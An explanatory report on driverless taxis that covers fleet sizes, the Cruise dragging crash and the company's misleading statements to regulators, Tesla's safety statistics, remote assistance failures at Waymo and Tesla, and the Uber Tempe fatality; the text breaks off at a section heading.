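Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By August, it was providing around half a million paid trips a week in 15 US cities, according to a report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). Rides grew much more slowly than the number of places served, which suggests the newer services are still small.

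Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that counted more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December 2026, about 0.13% of the million Musk forecast for 2020. Zoox, an Amazon company that builds a taxi without a steering wheel, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). The recall gives a rough idea of the size of its fleet. The largest Chinese operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Apollo Go's figures here date from 2025 and have probably grown since.

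| Operator | Vehicles | Where it carries passengers | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,067 in a recall of December 2025 | 15 US cities | About 500,000 paid trips a week, August 2026 |
| Tesla | More than 1,300, December 2026 | Six driverless markets in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area with a person in the car | Safety report gives miles, not rides |
| Zoox | More than 100, July 2026 | Paid service in Las Vegas | Began charging in 2026 |
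| Apollo Go | More than 1,000, 2025 | 22 cities, October 2025 | Peak above 250,000 a week, October 2025 |

### The Cruise collision

In 2023 Cruise was Waymo's closest American competitor. On 10 August that year, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve the number of cars it ran.

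On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

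Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed the collision for an investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel published in January 2024. It found that the car's software had classified a frontal impact with a person as a side impact, and so carried out the manoeuvre planned for side impacts, which was to pull over. Cruise's software kept the car still after some collisions but moved it out of traffic after others, since a vehicle stopped in a lane may cause another crash.

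The software had also lost track of the woman. A camera on the car's left side still showed her legs, but the system did not correctly identify or keep tracking them. The car stopped again because of abnormal wheel movement, not because it had detected her.

Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it becomes dangerous if the car's software hasn't identified what it hit. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash.

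### What Cruise told regulators

By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. In video meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, staff played or tried to play the full footage but did not mention the dragging. They expected officials to see it in the video, although connection problems interrupted playback in some meetings. The DMV later said it had seen only the footage up to the car's first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and showed journalists a clip that ended before it.

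On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them. Cruise and GM had hired the firm, so it was not fully independent. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA.

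Cruise later returned to some roads with people behind the wheel, but never resumed its driverless taxi service. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the taxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM did not name the collision as the reason, but Cruise had been without a driverless service for more than a year, during which Waymo passed 150,000 paid rides a week.

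### Tesla takes its monitors out

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). The cars were Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to the public, and an employee usually sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The first passengers were invited. One of them wrote in a post that a 42-minute ride was almost perfect, except for a railway crossing where the monitor had to intervene (reproduced in Fortune, 2025).

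Within weeks NHTSA was asking Tesla about videos of robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, it told investors that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September the total had passed a million, after Tesla took monitors out of most of its operations outside the Bay Area (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*). California's permit rules still require a person in the car in the Bay Area.

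On the same day, Tesla offered the first public rides in the Cybercab, a two-door taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. By December the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on the 10th. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators are investigating whether Tesla properly certified the vehicle.

The service also had to close at night. In early September it ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and Tesla later extended Austin's hours to 11 p.m. and then midnight. Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Tesla's cars do not have lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo and Zoox use to measure distances.

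### Is zero injuries good evidence?

Tesla's October safety report covers about 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the report lists no injuries caused by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. It also estimates how many crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance.

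By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, a fleet that should have *m* crashes has none with probability e^(−*m*). Tesla's estimates give these results:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 0.52 | 59% |

If 9.1 is the right expectation, zero injuries is very unlikely to be luck. The pedestrian and cyclist result provides almost no evidence, because average human drivers would probably have hit nobody either.

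The expectation of 9.1 is doubtful, however, because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash, another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so Tesla would have at least one under Waymo's rule. Adding this one crash would not make luck a likely explanation, because with 9.1 expected, one or none would occur by chance only about once in 900 times.

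The larger problem is that Tesla's figure for human drivers may not follow the same rule. It works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25, which includes drivers hit by someone else. If Tesla's estimate includes them too, it is too high for this comparison. In a typical two-vehicle crash only one vehicle runs into the other, so the comparable expected number of crashes might be nearer five, and the chance of zero would then be about 0.7%.

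The result weakens further with Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, which leaves out unreported crashes. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 4.6 injury crashes over Tesla's distance. Halving that number to allow for the first-contact rule leaves 2.3, and the chance of zero crashes rises to 10%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that changing the benchmark can turn overwhelming evidence into weak evidence.

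Where and when the taxis drive also affects the comparison. Tesla compares them with human drivers using local police data, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Those data would overstate the risk of human driving on the taxis' routes if they included faster or more dangerous roads. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes the commercial service as confined to low-speed streets and car parks. About 28% of the miles were at night and less than 4% in rain. The taxis also did not run in the early hours of the morning, when more people drive drunk.

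Tesla's driverless record leaves out miles driven with a monitor in the car. Waymo does the same, and it is the right way to measure how the cars drive on their own. But Tesla decides which streets and cars are ready to go without monitors, so the record starts with conditions the company already considers manageable. The cars may do worse when the service expands to harder conditions.

Kalra and Paddock's method, which needs no estimate for human drivers, shows that zero injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 per million miles. The count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi struck first, and it relies on Tesla's own classification. The result is an encouraging start, but no outside researcher has checked it as IIHS checked Waymo's record, which covers about 87 times as many miles.

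On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that the company did not say whether these included supervised driving. In late October the driverless fleet was covering a little over half a million miles a week. At that pace it would have reached only about 6.5 million miles by the announcement, so the 10 million may include both supervised and driverless miles.

### The crashes in federal data

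Tesla has reported more crashes to NHTSA than its list of zeros suggests. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Monitors were on board in 19 of them, two of which caused injuries. The other 24 were driverless, and one of those sent someone to hospital. It may be the crash that Tesla's first-contact rule excludes. Remote employees were driving in five of the 43 crashes.

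Most of the crashes were minor. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) reports a median speed before impact of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph, using figures from the news site Electrek. A low speed can mean that another driver hit a waiting taxi or that the taxi misjudged a simple manoeuvre. In September, a pickup truck ran into a Cybercab that had stopped in traffic, and another Cybercab, with a passenger inside, drove over a raised concrete edge and a pavement before dropping off the kerb.

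Four more Cybercab crashes are in the separate federal file for Level 2 systems, because test drivers were supervising the cars, which had steering wheels. One car crashed at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two of the other crashes involved minor injuries. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so the public cannot tell who was at fault.

Crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Mileage grew faster, so the crash rate appears to have fallen, although Motorhead presents the rise in crashes as a deterioration. Comparing the crashes with Tesla's successive mileage totals gives very roughly 24 crashes per million miles up to late July, 15 in August and 6 in September. The dates do not line up exactly, and later filings may add to September's count. Over the whole period, the rate was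 about 12 per million miles, roughly twice Waymo's reported rate for 2026, but the comparison is imprecise because there were only 24 crashes.

Earlier claims that Tesla's taxis crash far more often than people do also need correcting. Jacobs compared Tesla's nine crashes in about 500,000 monitored miles, or one every 55,000 miles, with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. But the federal count of Tesla's crashes includes minor contacts, and the human figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles would by itself change the human figure to about one every 300,000 miles. The monitored cars may still have been worse than human drivers, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

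TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also examining allegations that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, although none of the incidents involved a collision or injury.

### Why the forecasts missed

A car can handle ordinary traffic well and still be unready to drive without supervision, because the remaining problems are rare and varied. The woman under the Cruise car was one such case. Zoox's recall came after its software failed to recognise smoke and a vehicle drove into an active emergency. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Engineers can fix each problem once they know about it, but they can't easily predict how many others remain, so it is hard to name a completion date.

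Successful demonstrations hide this difficulty. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a car needs rescuing at random once every 10,000 miles on average. It would have a 74% chance of completing a 3,000-mile drive across the US without help, but a fleet of such cars driving half a million miles a week would need rescuing about 50 times a week. So even if Musk's coast-to-coast drive had happened on time, it would have been little evidence that Tesla could run a taxi service.

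Companies can also prepare a demonstration in ways they cannot prepare an ordinary taxi ride. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself to the company's offices. Ashok Elluswamy, now its head of AI, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance. While Tesla was preparing the video, drivers had taken control, and a car had hit a fence while trying to park.

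After a company says it has launched in a city, its taxi service may still be much less useful than residents would expect. A Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a five-mile Tesla trip that would normally take 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). The article also describes cars dropping passengers off 15 minutes from destinations inside the service area.

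Optimistic dates were also good for business. In 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, with $1.35 billion of it conditional on the cars being ready for commercial service. Tesla has sold a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016, so confidence in future software could help sell cars. Fortune described the early Robotaxi publicity as a distraction from falling sales. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, with targets that include a million robotaxis in operation.

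These incentives help explain why companies chose early dates and publicized them heavily, but the forecasters may still have been sincere. GM spent more than $10 billion trying to make its forecast come true, and Ford and Lyft also paid for development before giving up.

### Where the sceptics were wrong

Other forecasts were too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers would struggle to take over. They found it "hard to imagine" anyone discovering the rules that could reproduce a driver's behaviour. Six years later Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human control, and Waymo's cars now make such turns with no one at the wheel. Levy and Murnane were more accurate about the rules, since developers came to rely heavily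 on software that learns from examples.

When Ford gave up on Argo AI in 2022, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Four years later, Waymo has reached substantial scale. Its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish Waymo's results separately, so Farley may still be right about profit.

In February 2026 Fortune quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study in July provided much of that evidence for Waymo. Tesla has run taxis without lidar or staff on board, which some doubted it would ever do, but its record is too short to show that they are as safe as Waymo's. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los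 Angeles Times that the best systems crash less often than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

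## Remote help for driverless cars: school buses, a power cut and remote driving

A driverless taxi still needs a person's help now and then. When its software can't determine what to do, the car sends a question to an employee in an office, who may be in another state or country. The hand-off between machine and person therefore still happens, but remotely. Waymo achieved its low crash rate with this help available, since its "rider-only" miles have no driver in the car but can include advice from outside it.

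A remote employee may see the street for the first time when the car's question arrives, whereas a driver who takes over has at least been in the car. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but a remote employee may have only seconds while traffic builds up behind the car.

### One request, from question to answer

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants don't watch its cars continuously, but wait for a car to contact them. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car needed help only with this one fact, which its software was uncertain about, and not with steering.

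The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies, sometimes with just a yes or no. In harder cases the assistant can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), as quoted by The Autopian. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the US Senate in a letter that its software can propose an unusual manoeuvre for the assistant to approve.

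The automated driving system keeps steering and braking throughout, and it can reject the advice. This protects against some mistakes, such as a suggested path through a parked van that the car's sensors detect. It offers less protection when the system has requested help with something it can't work out, because it may then be unable to detect a wrong answer.

The car also needs a plan for when nobody replies. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A car on a crowded city street may have nowhere to pull over, so it may wait where it is.

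### Why delay matters more for remote driving

Network delay affects every movement a remote driver makes. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If a child steps into the road, a remote driver with the faster connection sees the child 150 milliseconds late, and the command to brake takes another 150 to reach the car. In those 0.3 seconds, which don't include the driver's reaction time, a car travels about 13 feet at 30 mph, four feet at 10 mph and less than one foot at 2 mph.

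Companies that allow remote driving therefore keep it slow. Tesla's remote staff may drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies. Waymo allows a trained employee to move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to clear a lane. In February 2026 the company told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

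Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Such a limit could probably be much higher. A half-second delay in answering a question about a parked bus makes little difference, though it might matter if a cyclist were about to pass. For most requests, having an assistant free to give the right answer matters more than a short delay.

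### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together with the earlier features, this change meant that a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room while the stop arm was still out.

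The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The school districts counted more incidents. Austin's district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

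Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December to formally record the repair. The company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would.

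The Waymo car that sent its question on 12 January already had the update. It was empty and had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed after the Waymo car had sent the question. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. There was no crash.

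In this case the software stopped the car correctly, and a person's answer set it moving again. The November repair was for cars that wrongly calculated they were in a bus's way, so it may not have prevented this. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow, but neither is likely to explain what happened. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences concerns its overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second could not have hidden a stop arm that stayed out the whole time. The assistant may have misread the picture or the question, but the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

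The NTSB is also investigating a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's repair worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency found in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

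The repair did not end the problem, since incidents continued afterward, but it may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the repair was much longer, so most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if there were fewer per month. School districts may also have looked harder for violations once they knew about them. On the other hand, a lack of citations is weaker evidence that the repair worked than a lack of violations would be, because someone has to record a violation and pursue it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that time.

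It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more often than people do. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so the offence is not rare among people. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, roughly estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encounters and how many it passes illegally.

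### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars could in principle handle this, because their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

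But at some of these junctions the software asked a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had added the check as a precaution in its early deployments, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. It also worked at first on 20 December. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the city's supervisors at a hearing that the cars met more dark junctions and sent more requests as the power cut went on into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Assistants could not answer all the requests promptly, so cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

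*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026). That many separate cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet, so some cars probably stopped more than once. There was roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 dark-signal crossings, although gridlock may have caused some of the stops.

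### How a small team falls behind

For example, suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. That adds up to 8.3 hours of work every hour, enough to keep about eight people busy. If each car instead needs help every three minutes, the work rises twentyfold and keeps about 167 people busy.

Suppose the company has 30 people on duty, more than three times the number it needs on an ordinary day. In the emergency, working at full speed, they can answer 3,600 requests an hour, so each car gets help about every 17 minutes. The car spends half a minute of that time getting help, drives for two and a half minutes and stands still for the remaining 14, so most of the fleet is blocking the road at any moment.

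The real situation may have been worse than this arithmetic suggests. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others, so a car could get an assistant's permission to move and still have nowhere to go. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a company that treats each car separately may struggle to work out which one to free first. He also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

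Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation and fewer requests for help. In the hypothetical fleet, reducing requests from one every three minutes to one every half hour would cut the number of people needed from 167 to 17, which is far easier than hiring 137 more. But more cars now cross dark junctions without a person checking first, so the change is safe only if the software's decisions are good enough.

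The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But at the hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many assistants it had per car or when it would have more capacity. Jain said the location of the company's overseas assistants had played no part in the failure. That is plausible, since the cars waited for minutes and the extra network delay is a tenth of a second.

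Waymo cars also stalled in San Francisco's holiday traffic on the Fourth of July, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). Some of the cars that have stalled in the city ran out of charge or needed a tow, and a better rule for dark signals would solve neither problem.

Smith also questions whether a car that depends on such help belongs at Level 4. SAE International accepts a stop in a traffic lane as a minimal risk condition, but Smith wants a stricter minimum. He argues that Level 3 would be a more suitable label for a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, because the car is in effect waiting for a person to rescue it.

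A whole fleet can also stop when its technology fails, as in the Wuhan malfunction that Engadget reported. More remote assistants would have helped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, which were mostly working and waiting for answers. In Wuhan, extra staff may have been able to do little until engineers restored the system. Human drivers seldom all stop at once for the same reason, so a city's emergency plans may not allow for a whole fleet stopping.

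### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla goes further than remote advice and lets employees drive its robotaxis from a distance. By October 2026 it had reported five collisions that happened while they were doing so:

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
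| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A large rubbish container | 1 mph |

The details come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), which is based on an analysis by the news site Electrek of the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The reports include a field for who was driving, and Tesla listed a remote operator in the two August cases. At that point Tesla had filed 36 reports on robotaxi incidents.

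In the July 2025 case, the safety monitor in the car could not get it to move. A remote driver took over, accelerated and turned left, and the car went over the kerb into the fence. When remote drivers took control in the two August cases, the car in Dallas had stopped between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and the other car was in an alley between a utility pole and the container. The speeds were low, and the two August reports list only property damage.

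Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff drive, so outsiders can't tell whether five collisions is a lot. The rate would be one in 100 if staff had taken over 500 times, but one in 10,000 if they had taken over 50,000 times. Even if the number of takeovers were known, comparing remote drivers with the automated system would be unfair, because remote drivers mostly get cars that are already stuck. The fair test is whether a person driving from inside the same car would have hit the fence or the parked SUV.

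### What companies told Senator Markey

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's Commerce Committee, sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. The table shows where those staff work and the network delays the companies gave his office. The delays are typical one-way figures unless marked otherwise.

| Company | One-way delay | Where remote staff work |
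|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | US |
| Nuro | 200 ms | US |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | US |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | US |

Waymo was the only company with overseas assistants, who make up half its remote workforce. They must hold a driving licence from the country where they work, but not a US one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable for questions that depend on local law, such as when to stop for a school bus, and weaker for questions about whether an object in the road is a bag. His office did not report how many wrong answers each centre gives,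 which would help in judging the risk. Only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

None of the seven companies would say how often its cars need help. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so comparing their figures could mislead people. That is a good reason not to rank companies by these figures, as with disengagement counts, but each company's figures would still be worth publishing because they could show whether its own cars were becoming more independent.

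Waymo's other figures allow a rough upper limit on how often its cars need help. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour. On these assumptions, the cars needed help at most about once every three miles on average. The true rate is probably much lower, because staff need time between requests and some of the 70 do other work, but the companies have disclosed too little to calculate it.

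Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days in a row. They take breaks away from their desks, complete fatigue training and may not use personal devices in the workspace. Mackworth's findings apply only partly to them, because an assistant who waits for an alert doesn't have to detect a rare signal on a dull screen. The harder task is to judge an unfamiliar scene correctly, perhaps late in a night shift and after many requests in which the obvious answer was right.

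Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. He also announced that he was working on a bill to set reporting requirements and standards for network delay and for the staff's location and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### When driverless cars block emergency crews

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. SFCTA counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo told the state's Public Utilities Commission in January that there had been a "small number of instances". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a single car can delay an ambulance.

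City staff could not easily reach Waymo. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, he said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved another two, a company spokesman said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

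Reaching the remote staff doesn't always solve the problem. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at the city's fire department, told the hearing that they sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer could not have done that with a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

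Remote help worked better after the collision with a child in Santa Monica that January, when the assistant had one car to deal with and a clear place to send it. NTSB investigators found that the assistant, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required companies to run a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, compared with the earlier 53-minute wait. The law also covers electronic instructions for cars to avoid an emergency scene. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the March hearing. Further state requirements, under SB 1246, start in July 2028.

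In July 2026 Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through crime scenes or causing traffic to back up at junctions. A rule on telephone response times can make a company hire enough people to answer calls, but they may not be able to move the car remotely, and someone on the street may still have to get in and drive it.

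## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel with a clear view of the road, ready to take over if the software made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

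The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber intended the system for Level 4 automation, but it was still under development and needed constant supervision. The operator was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and the software had been driving without a break for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting.

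### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar; classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
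| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left at 39 mph |

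Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed from about 44 mph by then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its "goal", meaning what objects of that type usually do. But whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. A single position doesn't show movement, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a vehicle or bicycle classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would follow its own lane, alongside the Volvo. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It kept discarding the positions recorded by the sensors that would have shown Herzberg moving across the road.

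The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, and only if the classification stayed the same. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

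### Why the car did not brake hard

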